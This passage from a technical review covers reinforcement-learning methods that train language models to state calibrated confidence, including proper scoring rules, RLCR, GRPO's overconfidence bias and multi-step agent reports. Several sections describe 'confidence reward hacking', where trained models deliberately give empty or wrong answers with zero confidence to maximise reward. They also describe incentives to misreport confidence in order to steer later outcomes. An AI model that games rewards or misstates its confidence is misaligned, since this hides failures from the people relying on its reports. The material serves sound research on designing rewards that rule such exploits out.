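# Training language models to report calibrated confidence over multi-step interactions

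## Calibration, proper scoring rules and what their guarantee assumes

A language model can state how likely its answer is to be right, for example by adding "confidence: 70%". People and programs can use this number to decide whether to accept the answer, check it first, or take the question elsewhere. Models often overstate this probability, so several research groups have used reinforcement learning to train them to state numbers that match how often they are right. The reward comes from proper scoring rules, a family of formulas that dates back to weather forecasting in 1950. Under such a rule, a forecaster maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability it actually believes.

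The guarantee covers a single forecast of an event that the forecaster cannot influence. A chatbot in a long conversation, or an agent that edits files and runs tests, makes many reports, and each one can change what the user asks next or whether the work succeeds. Honest reporting may then no longer maximize the expected total score, even when each report is scored with a proper rule.

### What a confidence report is about

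A confidence report is a model's stated probability that a specific claim is true. When the model answers a single quiz question, the claim is that its answer is right. In a longer task, the report could refer to several claims. Suppose an agent trying to fix a bug reads files, edits code and runs tests over forty actions. Each action is a turn, and the whole interaction over which the agent collects reward is an episode. If the agent reports 0.7 at the twelfth turn, that could be the probability that its current diagnosis is right, that its next edit will bring the fix closer, or that the tests will pass at the end. A correct diagnosis can be followed by a bad fix, and an episode can succeed despite a useless edit, so an honest agent may need to report a different number for each claim at the same turn.

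Most methods train a model's confidence to predict whether the current answer or step is correct. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues that confidence should instead predict whether the task will eventually succeed. Long tasks can be completed in many ways, so several actions may be acceptable at one step and it is unclear what "correct" means for any of them, but each episode clearly ends in success or failure. This argument is convincing for the text-based household and shopping tasks in Hathidara's experiments, but weaker when someone can check each step, as in a proof.

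The time of the report also matters, since an honest estimate of success can be 0.4 early in a task and 0.95 at the end. Hathidara's target is the probability of success given the history so far, which the agent must estimate while most of the work lies ahead. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the probability of success for coding agents from the complete record of what the agent did. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) also uses the whole record, whereas earlier methods typically looked only at the final action.

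### Calibration, and why it is not enough

Reports are calibrated if, among all reports of a given probability, the claim is true that fraction of the time. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard illustration: if a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on 70% of those days. Calibration is a property of a collection of reports, so a single report of 0.7 followed by a dry day doesn't show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

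The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts the reports into groups, finds the gap in each group between the average report and the share of claims that came true, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all reports) × |share true - average report|

A calibration error of zero means perfect calibration. To measure the error, Gokul and colleagues group identical confidence reports. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) train a model to give an answer and a confidence report together, and they group the reports into ten bins.

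Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. Fifty are easy, and it succeeds on 45 of them; fifty are hard, and it succeeds on 15. Its overall success rate, the base rate, is 60%. Here are three ways it might report:

| Way of reporting | Report on easy tasks | Report on hard tasks | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Informed | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Exaggerated | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The base-rate reports have a perfect ECE but are useless to anyone deciding which tasks to hand to a human. They lack sharpness, the degree to which reports separate likely successes from likely failures. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same point about rain forecasts. Always forecasting the base rate is calibrated, but finer forecasts let people fit their decisions to their needs. The exaggerated reports have the worst ECE of the three, yet most users would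 still prefer them to a constant 0.6.

Hathidara trained an agent in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward. Hathidara acknowledges that much of this improvement came from the agent learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful episodes, and the agent's average reported confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16 over the same training.

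ECE would also make a poor reward, because a forecaster can lower it by misreporting. Gokul and colleagues describe a forecaster who honestly reports 0.5 for heads on a run of coin flips and sees more heads than tails. If some later events are certain not to happen, the forecaster can report 0.5 for a few of them too, until half the events given 0.5 have happened. These false reports bring the ECE to zero, whereas honest reports would usually leave it above zero because of sampling noise.

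### Scores under which honesty pays

A scoring rule avoids this by grading each report against its own outcome. Write q for the report and y for the outcome, 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The Brier score is

-(q - y)^2

and the logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: log q if the claim is true, log(1 - q) if it is false. Many papers drop the minus sign and treat the Brier score as a penalty. With the sign it works as a reward, and higher is better. The Brier score never falls below -1. The logarithmic score has no lower bound, and a report of 1 on a false claim earns minus infinity.

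A scoring rule is proper if reporters maximize their expected score by reporting their true belief, and strictly proper if any other report gives them a lower expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with first looking, in 1950, for a score that forecasters could not improve by misreporting their beliefs, and John McCarthy with first stating the general property clearly, in 1956.

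To check the Brier score, let p be the reporter's belief that the claim is true. The reporter expects

-p(1 - q)^2 - (1 - p)q^2

The derivative with respect to q is 2p(1 - q) - 2(1 - p)q, which simplifies to 2(p - q). It is positive while q is below p, zero at q = p, and negative above. The honest report is the only maximum. Multiplying out the same expression gives something more useful:

expected score = -p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2

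Only the last term contains q. A misreport therefore costs exactly (q - p)^2, whatever p is.

Suppose a reporter believes a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true. Under the quadratic score, an honest report scores -0.16 if the claim is true and -0.36 if it is false, so its expected score is 0.6 × (-0.16) + 0.4 × (-0.36) = -0.24. A report of 0.7 scores -0.09 or -0.49, with an expected score of -0.25. The exaggeration lowers the expected score by 0.01, which is (0.7 - 0.6)^2. Under the logarithmic score (with natural logarithms), the same exaggeration lowers it by about 0.023. The honest report is again the only one that maximizes the expected score, but the loss from misreporting is now the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

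Some sensible-looking scores lack this property. Suppose the reward were minus the absolute difference, -|q - y|. A reporter with a belief of 0.6 would average -0.48 by reporting 0.6 and -0.40 by reporting 1. Under this score, the reporter would do best to round every belief to 0 or 1.

The squared penalty is almost flat near the truth, which is a weakness. Reporting a confidence 0.01 away from the true belief lowers the expected score by only 0.0001, so any side benefit that grows in proportion to the report will outweigh the penalty for a small enough exaggeration. If users liked confident replies and their approval added 0.2 × q to the reward, where q is the reported confidence, the best report for a belief of 0.6 would be 0.7.

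The Brier score also ranks the table's three ways of reporting sensibly, with averages of -0.15 for the informed reports, -0.16 for the exaggerated ones and -0.24 for the base-rate ones. *Calibeating* (2022) splits the Brier penalty into calibration, the average squared gap between a report and the success rate among cases given that report, and refinement, the variance of outcomes among identical reports. The split explains the order, since the exaggerated reports lose 0.01 on calibration and 0.15 on refinement, while the base-rate reports lose nothing on calibration and 0.24 on refinement. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) traces the split to Sanders in 1963 and its extension to proper scoring rules in general to DeGroot and Fienberg twenty years later.

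Hathidara's agent looks less impressive by this standard. Over all steps, a constant report of 0.057 would have scored -0.054. The four trained versions scored between -0.044 and -0.054, so the weakest did about as well as the constant. In the first three steps of each episode, where the base rate was 20%, the trained versions scored between -0.137 and -0.157, better than the -0.161 for a constant report of that base rate.

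### Why near-certainty pays

Set q = p in the formula above and the misreporting cost vanishes. What remains is the honest expected score, G(p), which for the Brier score is -p(1 - p). It is what a truthful reporter with belief p expects to earn:

| Belief p | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(p) | -0.25 | -0.24 | -0.09 | -0.0099 | 0 |

The expected scores are the same for p and 1 - p, so an honest reporter can expect to score as well on a claim that is almost surely false as on one that is almost surely true. Its expected score is higher on questions whose answers are nearly certain, and on a coin flip it cannot exceed -0.25.

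*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses the graph of G to explain why scoring rules work. The graph is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points lies above it. The height at 1 of the tangent to G at the report q is the score if the claim is true, and its height at 0 is the score if the claim is false. A reporter with belief p expects the average of these two scores, with weights p and 1 - p, which is the tangent's height at p. For q = 0.7, the two scores are -0.09 and -0.49, and the tangent's height at p = 0.6 is -0.25, while the curve's height there is -0.24. A convex curve never lies below its tangents, so the reporter gets the highest expected score from the tangent that touches the curve at p, which means reporting p.

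The incentive to be honest thus comes from the convexity of G, the expected score of an honest report. Apart from technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when G is strictly convex, so a designer cannot avoid convexity by choosing another strictly proper rule. Waghmare and Ziegel present this theorem, which goes back to McCarthy and to Leonard Savage, in terms of penalties, so their curve is concave. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives G for the logarithmic score as p log p + (1 - p) log(1 - p), which is also convex. If G were a straight line, every tangent would coincide with it, and the score would be the same whatever the reporter said.

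The same curvature rewards information. In the example of the 100 tasks, an agent that cannot tell easy tasks from hard ones holds a belief of 0.6 throughout and scores -0.24. An agent that can tell them apart holds a belief of 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half, and it scores -0.15. This incentive is healthy for a forecaster who cannot influence the outcomes, because such a forecaster has to learn more to score higher.

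A reporter who can influence events can also reach the high ends of the curve by bringing about easier questions or pushing an uncertain outcome towards certainty. The failures that involve later questions and outcomes all come from this. Suppose a false report now would replace a later question on which the reporter's belief is 0.5 with one on which it is 0.95. The expected score for an honest report on the later question would rise from -0.25 to -0.0475. This gain of 0.2025 is larger than the expected loss from any false report that differs from the reporter's current belief by less than 0.45.

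### How reinforcement learning uses the score

Reinforcement learning treats a language model as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. The model samples a response, and a program computes a numerical reward for it. Training then makes responses with above-average reward more probable and those with below-average reward less probable. A response's advantage is its reward minus the average. In the simplest case an episode is a single response, but an agent's episode runs over many turns and may include rewards along the way.

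Training needs an estimate of the average reward. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, 64 in *DeepSeekMath*, and compares each response's reward with the group's mean. Older methods instead train a second model to predict the reward. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so training makes the stated confidence and the reasoning before it either both more likely or both less likely.

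GRPO in its original form also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. This looks like harmless rescaling, but it can undo the work of a proper scoring rule. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and four sampled responses report 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The Brier score supplies the reward. Averaged over both possible outcomes, the advantages are:

| Report | Mean subtracted | Mean subtracted, then divided by standard deviation |
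|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.005 | -0.37 |
| 0.6 | +0.015 | +0.02 |
| 0.7 | +0.005 | +0.19 |
| 0.8 | -0.025 | +0.16 |

With subtraction alone, training favours the honest 0.6, but adding the division makes it favour 0.7, and even 0.8 does better than 0.6. This is because the four rewards are further apart when the event doesn't happen than when it does, so the division shrinks the penalties for overconfidence more than the gains.

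Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found and measured this effect with the logarithmic score as the reward. In a small simulation with known probabilities, GRPO drove the reports to the lowest available number wherever the true probability was below one half, and to the highest wherever it was above. The ECE was 0.24, against 0.002 without the division. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, to predict the results of gene-editing experiments. The ECE was 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was nearly identical, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the miscalibration. Damani and colleagues left the division out when they trained their model.

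A reward is incentive compatible if honest reporting maximises expected total reward. This does not guarantee that training will reach that maximum, and in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments it did not, although the reward was strictly proper. The term also does not describe a model's motives. Training makes reports that received higher rewards more frequent, so a model can drift into misreporting without any intention to deceive.

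Once a model has written down its answer, the answer is right or wrong, so its objective probability of being correct is 1 or 0, as Damani and colleagues point out. A predictor with limited information and computing power can still be uncertain which it is. For training purposes, the model's "belief" p is the rate at which the claim comes true in cases that look the same to the model.

### The assumptions

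The proof that honesty is optimal held p fixed, varied q, and looked at one score alone. Written out, it assumes that:

- the report does not affect the outcome;
- the report does not affect which questions come later;
- the weight on the score does not depend on the outcome;
- the report carries no other stakes for the reporter.

McCarthy (1956) stated the condition that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this condition and studies performative predictions, which change the probability of the event they predict. An agent's confidence reports can easily violate the condition. Hathidara wants these reports so that a controller can decide at each step whether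 the agent should continue, check its work or hand over to a human. If a report of 0.2 brings in a human who then finishes the job, the report has changed the probability it was supposed to state.

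## Rewarding an answer and its confidence together

The assumption that the reporter has no influence on the outcome holds for a weather forecaster, but it fails for a language model even on a single question, because the model chooses the answer that its confidence report is about. Even when it cannot find the right answer, it can always write one it knows is wrong and correctly report zero confidence.

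### The Brier score on its own

Suppose the Brier score is the whole reward. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right and the model honestly reports p as its confidence, its expected reward is -p(1 - p). If it instead answers "banana" to a question about a date and reports a confidence of 0, its reward is 0, the highest possible. This is more than the expected reward for its best answer, unless that answer is certain to be right. The reward therefore encourages the model to report its confidence honestly but to give a useless answer whenever it has any doubt.

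Damani and colleagues observed this when they further trained a model that had already learned to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. The Brier score was the only reward for content. The model ended up giving empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy was 0% while its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0.

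One remedy is to apply the reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence. Damani and colleagues did this in a second run with the same reward. Accuracy held at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08. They credit the idea to Rewarding Doubt, a method Stangel and colleagues published in 2025. It trains confidence reports with a logarithmic score, clipped to keep the penalty finite. Rewarding only the text after the answer suits a model that already answers as well as it can, because the reward doesn't train it to answer better.

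### Adding a payment for right answers

To train both abilities at once, Damani and colleagues add a correctness reward to the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q for the reported confidence, the reward is

y - (q - y)^2

A right answer with a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns -0.64. A surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 still earns 0, but now an honest attempt does better. The model expects p from the correctness reward and -p(1 - p) - (q - p)^2 from the Brier score, which add up to

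expected reward = p^2 - (q - p)^2

An honest model therefore expects p^2.

Damani and colleagues prove a two-part theorem that follows from this formula. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when q = p. When confidence is reported honestly, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. For example, with honest reports, the expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance.

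When a model reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward under RLCR is p^2, where p is its chance of answering correctly. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore adds only 0.03, whereas raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward would add 0.1 in both cases. RLCR gives the model little incentive to improve on questions it nearly always gets wrong. A larger reward for correct answers would fix this. If a correct answer earned L instead of 1, the expected reward would be (L - 1)p + p^2, which for any L above 1 rises at a rate of at least L - 1, even when p is near 0.

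The second part of the theorem requires the reward for a right answer to be at least as large as the calibration penalty for a right answer minus the penalty for a wrong one, at the same honest confidence p. Under the Brier score, this difference is (1 - p)^2 - p^2, or 1 - 2p, which never exceeds 1. Under the logarithmic score, it is log((1 - p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite reward is large enough for every p.

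Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer plus the logarithmic score of the reported confidence, using natural logarithms. If a model honestly reports its probability p of being correct, its expected reward is 0 at p = 0, falls to about -0.31 near p = 0.27, and returns to 0 at about p = 0.65. Between those two zeros, the model would get a higher expected reward by giving an answer it is sure is wrong and reporting zero confidence. The logarithmic score is proper, like the Brier score, so a proper score alone does not ensure that a model choosing its own answer will pick the one most likely to be correct.

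### What RLCR did to a real model

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. The eight paragraphs supplied with each question included both of those needed for the answer in a third of cases, only one in another third, and neither in the rest, so low confidence was often warranted. The model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, discussed what might be wrong with that answer, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

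For comparison, they trained the same base model with a reward for correctness alone. They also trained a second seven-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict when the correctness-trained model was right. The tests used HotpotQA questions that came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other datasets | ECE on other datasets |
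|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The correctness-trained model's ECE of 0.37 is its error rate, because it reported close to 100% confidence on almost every question and got 37% of them wrong. Its confidence also didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When a right answer and a wrong answer were picked at random, the model did no better than chance at giving the right one higher confidence, while the RLCR model did so 69% of the time.

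The RLCR model's confidence reports are useful but far from sharp. Its average Brier score on HotpotQA was -0.21, and always reporting 0.62 would have scored about -0.24. Much of the fall in ECE therefore came from learning the base rate, as with Hathidara's household agent. Its ECE of 0.21 on the other datasets is still large.

A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems. RLCR cut the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, matching the classifier. Accuracy was almost the same with RLCR (72.7%) as with the correctness reward (72.9%). On datasets outside mathematics, accuracy was slightly lower with RLCR (50.9%) than with the correctness reward (52.5%). The evidence that improving calibration doesn't reduce accuracy is therefore good for the kind of question used in training, but mixed for other kinds.

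The gain came mostly from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the correctness-trained model to discuss its uncertainty before stating a confidence, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip this discussion, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below 0.34. The size of the gain varied between models. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, ECE was 0.23 under RLCR and 0.36 under the correctness reward.

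They also tested the logarithmic version, first on an artificial guessing game. Each question showed the model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. The prompt added that a model that was really unsure could answer -1, which was never right, with a confidence of 0. The model trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version answered -1 almost every time, and its accuracy was 0%. This follows from the formulas, because at a 34% chance of success, an honest attempt is worth about 0.12 under RLCR and about -0.30 under the logarithmic version.

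On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not cause this damage. Accuracy was 59.5% and the ECE was 0.07, both only slightly worse than with RLCR. Damani and colleagues suspect that the outcome depends on the data and model size. The prompt may matter too, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes produces, and the guessing-game prompt explicitly described the exploit.

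### Which rewards make trying worthwhile

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this failure confidence reward hacking: the model answers wrongly on purpose, with low confidence, because that pays more than trying. They ask which rewards rule it out. In RLCR the payment for a right answer is a fixed amount on top of the score. Tan and colleagues allow any pair of functions, with f(q) the reward for a right answer at confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and set three conditions:

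- f rises with q and g falls, so confidence helps when the answer is right and hurts when it is wrong;
- the expected reward p f(q) + (1 - p) g(q) is highest at q = p, so honesty pays;
- the honest value p f(p) + (1 - p) g(p) rises with p, so a better answer pays more.

Tan and colleagues call a reward non-hackable if it meets all three conditions. A weak version allows ties, such as a reward that stays the same when confidence changes. They also show that the condition on f and g separately is redundant, because any proper reward already meets it.

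Their main theorem gives a simple test for this definition. If the expected reward peaks at q = p, its slope there must be zero, so p f'(p) = -(1 - p) g'(p). Rearranging shows that f'(q)/(q - 1) and g'(q)/q are the same function, h(q). By the theorem, a reward is weakly non-hackable exactly when such an h exists, h is never positive, and f is at least as large as g as the confidence approaches 0. If h is always negative, the reward is also strictly non-hackable, with no ties. For RLCR, h is always -2.

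A comparison at zero confidence is enough for every question because the slope of the honest value is f(p) - g(p), as the remaining terms cancel. Since f never falls and g never rises, this difference is smallest at p = 0. If trying harder raises the expected reward there, it also does so at every higher confidence.

A designer who starts from a proper score therefore only has to check that, at a confidence of 0, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one. The Brier score alone fails this check because a right answer earns -1 and a wrong one earns 0. RLCR just passes because both earn 0. A plain correctness reward also passes, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but its h is zero, and the reported confidence doesn't affect the reward.

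Because RLCR only just passes, giving calibration more weight breaks it. Tan and colleagues test a reward they call Brier-2, which keeps the payment of 1 and doubles the Brier score. An honest model then expects p - 2p(1 - p), or 2p^2 - p. This is negative for every p between 0 and 0.5. The table compares the honest values, and a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 in every column:

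| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | RLCR | Brier-2 | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | -0.09 | 0.01 | -0.08 | -0.23 |
| 0.25 | -0.19 | 0.06 | -0.13 | -0.31 |
| 0.4 | -0.24 | 0.16 | -0.08 | -0.27 |
| 0.5 | -0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | -0.19 |
| 0.6 | -0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | -0.07 |
| 0.9 | -0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A model could also try on some attempts and write gibberish on others, lowering its confidence to match. This never scores higher than the better of always trying or never trying, because the honest value is a convex function of p, so between 0 and the model's true ability it is highest at one of the two ends. Under Brier-2, the best policy is full effort on questions the model has a better than even chance of getting right, and no effort on the rest.

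### Accuracy losses on hard questions

That predicts a selective kind of damage, which an average over all questions could hide. Tan and colleagues looked for it by training a three-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5 (3B) Instruct, with many different rewards and splitting the test questions by difficulty. Their version of HotpotQA counts a question as easy if both needed paragraphs are present, medium if one is missing and hard if both are. DeepMath-103K is a set of difficult mathematics problems. These are the accuracies after training:

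| Reward | HotpotQA: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 39.4% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| Brier-2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Same, with logarithmic score at weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 53.3% | 40.6% | 42.6% |

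On HotpotQA, the model trained with Brier-2 lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, relative to the model trained with the correctness reward. The logarithmic version reduced accuracy more at every difficulty level, which fits its higher break-even point of 0.65. On DeepMath, the model lost the ability to answer at all under both rewards. In such runs the model may reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Its ECE on DeepMath after training with Brier-2 was 0.005, so someone who checked only calibration would have judged the run very successful.

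Models trained with rewards that pass the test mostly kept their accuracy. So did models trained with the logarithmic score at a low weight, although that score fails the test in theory. Tan and colleagues chose a weight of 1/ln(202), about 0.19, and the lowest confidence their set-up allowed was 1/202. At that confidence, a right answer gets a reward of exactly 0 and a wrong one gets slightly less, so a model never gains by giving up. Setting a minimum confidence therefore fixes the problem with the logarithmic score, provided that the score's weight is small enough.

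The theory is better at predicting where hacking would increase the reward than whether training will lead to it. On BigMath, an easier set of mathematics problems, the model trained with Brier-2 solved 31.9% of the hard problems, almost as many as with the correctness reward (32.3%). Its average success rate on those problems was well below the break-even point of 0.5, so it had an incentive to give up, but it did not. A weak start does not explain the difference between DeepMath and BigMath, because before reinforcement learning the model solved 16% of the DeepMath problems and 25% of the BigMath problems, both far below one half.

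The two groups also got conflicting results with the logarithmic score. Damani and colleagues saw no hacking after training on HotpotQA questions with missing paragraphs, while Tan and colleagues saw severe hacking on very similar data with a smaller model. Tan and colleagues leave explaining when hacking emerges to future work. Until then, a successful run with a hackable reward is weak evidence that the next run will succeed, and a designer can avoid the risk with no drawback by choosing a reward that passes the test.

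All strictly non-hackable rewards share the same best policy, but they penalize errors differently. RLCR penalizes a report that is 0.1 too high as much as one that is 0.1 too low, while other rewards penalize overconfidence less or more than underconfidence. On BigMath, a reward that was very lenient towards overconfidence produced reports that exceeded accuracy by 18 percentage points on average. Reports exceeded accuracy by 2 points with RLCR and fell 4 points below it with one of the rewards that were strict about overconfidence. Accuracy was between 66% and 68% in all of these runs. Training stops short of the optimum, so how a reward penalizes deviations from it affects the model's final reports.

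Another limitation, whatever the choice of f and g, is that the model learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer, which may differ from the probability that the answer is correct. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA answers in training by exact match with a reference text, so a correct answer in different words would have been marked wrong. Tan and colleagues warn that grading errors can affect the confidence reports.

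### Exams with a penalty for wrong answers

Separate work on when a model should decline to answer leads to the same family of rewards. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that tests which measure only accuracy reward unwarranted guessing. An earlier version, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compares language models to students facing hard exam questions. If a blank earns no points and a wrong answer loses none, the student should always guess.

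Their alternative is to announce a confidence threshold t and set the penalty for wrong answers to match. A right answer earns 1 point, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 - t). For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, so a model with confidence p in its answer has an expected score of p - 3(1 - p) if it answers, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. In general, answering has a higher expected score than declining exactly when p exceeds t.

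A reward with one threshold can show only whether the model's belief is above or below it. Damani and colleagues tried such a reward, giving 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer, which puts the threshold at 0.5. The model was nearly as accurate as the one trained for correctness (62.1%), but its ECE was 0.31 when they made it answer every question and state a confidence.

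To get a full confidence report, one can imagine many exams at once, each with its own threshold. The model states a single number q, and this counts as answering every exam whose threshold is below q and declining the others. Jiayun Wu and colleagues and Sean Wu and colleagues built rewards in this way before Tan and colleagues, who worked out the general case. If w(t) is the weight on the exam with threshold t, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

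f(q) = integral of w(t) from 0 to q

g(q) = -(integral of w(t) × t/(1 - t) from 0 to q)

Tan and colleagues prove that these are exactly the weakly non-hackable rewards, up to adding one constant to f and another to g, where the constant for right answers is at least as large as the one for wrong answers. So anyone who builds a non-hackable confidence reward also chooses how much to care about each threshold, even if they don't mean to.

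RLCR is one of these averages. With the weight w(t) = 2(1 - t), the integrals give f(q) = 2q - q^2 and g(q) = -q^2, which are exactly its rewards for right and wrong answers. RLCR therefore gives the most weight to low thresholds and almost none to thresholds near 1. A model has no incentive to give up, because if it reports 0 it declines every exam and earns nothing, while if it reports honestly it answers only the exams on which it expects a gain. Adding up those gains, 2(p - t) for every t below p, gives p^2 again.

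Weighting all thresholds equally puts more emphasis on the high ones than RLCR does, which may seem better where errors have serious consequences. It gives f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 - q), so the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 1. Tan and colleagues found that this reward did well on HotpotQA and BigMath. On DeepMath, however, it reached only 33% on easy problems, 23% on medium and 29% on hard ones, far below the results with the correctness reward, even though it is non-hackable. This is possibly because the expected reward for an honest attempt is only about p^2/2 when p is small, so the model gains even less than under RLCR from getting better at problems it usually fails.

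### How GRPO can spoil a good reward

These results all concern the reward as the designer writes it, but the training algorithm can change that reward before the model learns from it. GRPO does this by dividing by the standard deviation, which causes the overconfidence described earlier. Bereket and Leskovec show that this division makes the weight on the score depend on the outcome, which breaks one of the assumptions behind honest reporting.

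Suppose every report in a group concerns the same event. Let s1 be the typical standard deviation of the group's rewards when the event happens, and s0 the one when it does not. The division then gives the score a weight of about 1/s1 in one case and 1/s0 in the other. With these weights, the report that training favours is no longer p but

(p/s1) / (p/s1 + (1 - p)/s0)

In the earlier example, with a belief of 0.6 and reports of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, s1 is about 0.08 and s0 is about 0.15, so training favours a report of about 0.73. As the reports move up, s0 grows relative to s1, which raises the favoured report again. Bereket and Leskovec describe this as a feedback loop that makes the model increasingly overconfident.

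Adding a reward for right answers does not prevent this bias. If all the responses in a group give the same right answer, each receives the same extra 1, and subtracting the group's average removes it. This leaves the Brier score with unequal weights. Bereket and Leskovec trained models only with the logarithmic score, but they also calculated the advantages for the Brier score and found the same bias. Tan and colleagues left out the division because of this bias.

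Other algorithms avoid the problem. Bereket and Leskovec also trained Qwen3-4B on the gene-editing task with PPO, which uses a second model to predict the reward, and with RLOO, which compares each response with the average of the others in its group. Both reached about the same ECE as GRPO without the division. In the standard GRPO run, the average score on held-out questions began to fall early in training, so a developer who tracked that score would have caught the problem.

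## Scoring a sequence of different questions

The rewards so far score one answer at a time. Suppose instead that a model works through forty quiz questions, states its confidence after each answer, and learns whether it was right before seeing the next question. The questions are fixed in advance, so the model's confidence reports cannot change what comes next. We also take the answers as given, since the previous section dealt with how the model chooses them.

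### Why adding up proper scores works

Let p_t be the probability that claim t is true, given everything the model has seen by then, including how the earlier claims turned out. The model reports q_t, which may depend on the same history. Its expected Brier score on that question is -p_t(1 - p_t) - (q_t - p_t)^2, as before. Adding this up over all T questions, and writing E for the average over possible histories, gives

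expected total = -E[sum of p_t(1 - p_t)] - E[sum of (q_t - p_t)^2]

The reports appear only in the second sum. The first sum is the same for every way of reporting, because neither the questions nor the outcomes depend on the reports. The expected total is therefore highest exactly when q_t = p_t on every question. Each misreport lowers the expected total by its squared gap, and no later report can make up for that loss. The same proof works for any strictly proper score, with that score's own loss in place of the squared gap.

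The outcomes may be correlated. If several questions concern the same article and the model learns that it misread the article, p_t falls for the remaining questions, and so do the honest reports.

A designer can also give some questions more weight than others, as long as the weights don't depend on the outcomes. Hathidara describes a "balanced" variant of the Brier reward that breaks this condition by giving successes and failures equal total weight within a group of attempts at one task. If one attempt in five succeeds, each success gets a weight of 2.5 and each failure 0.625. An agent that believes it has a 0.2 chance of success would then do best to report 0.5.

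Hathidara's reward can also include a term proportional to 4q(1 - q), which is meant to stop the reports from collapsing to 0 or 1. A sum of scores keeps reports honest only if every term is proper, and this term is not. With a weight of w on it, the best report is (p + 2w)/(1 + 4w) instead of p. For w = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 leads to a report of about 0.79.

### What goes wrong with calibration error

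Rewarding a low ECE over the whole sequence instead can encourage false reports because, as the earlier coin-flip example showed, a forecaster can use them to offset its earlier miscalibration.

The example from Gokul and colleagues has three equal blocks. The first block consists of fair coin flips, every outcome in the second is 0, and every outcome in the third is 1. The forecaster knows all this in advance, so the honest reports are 0.5, then 0, then 1.

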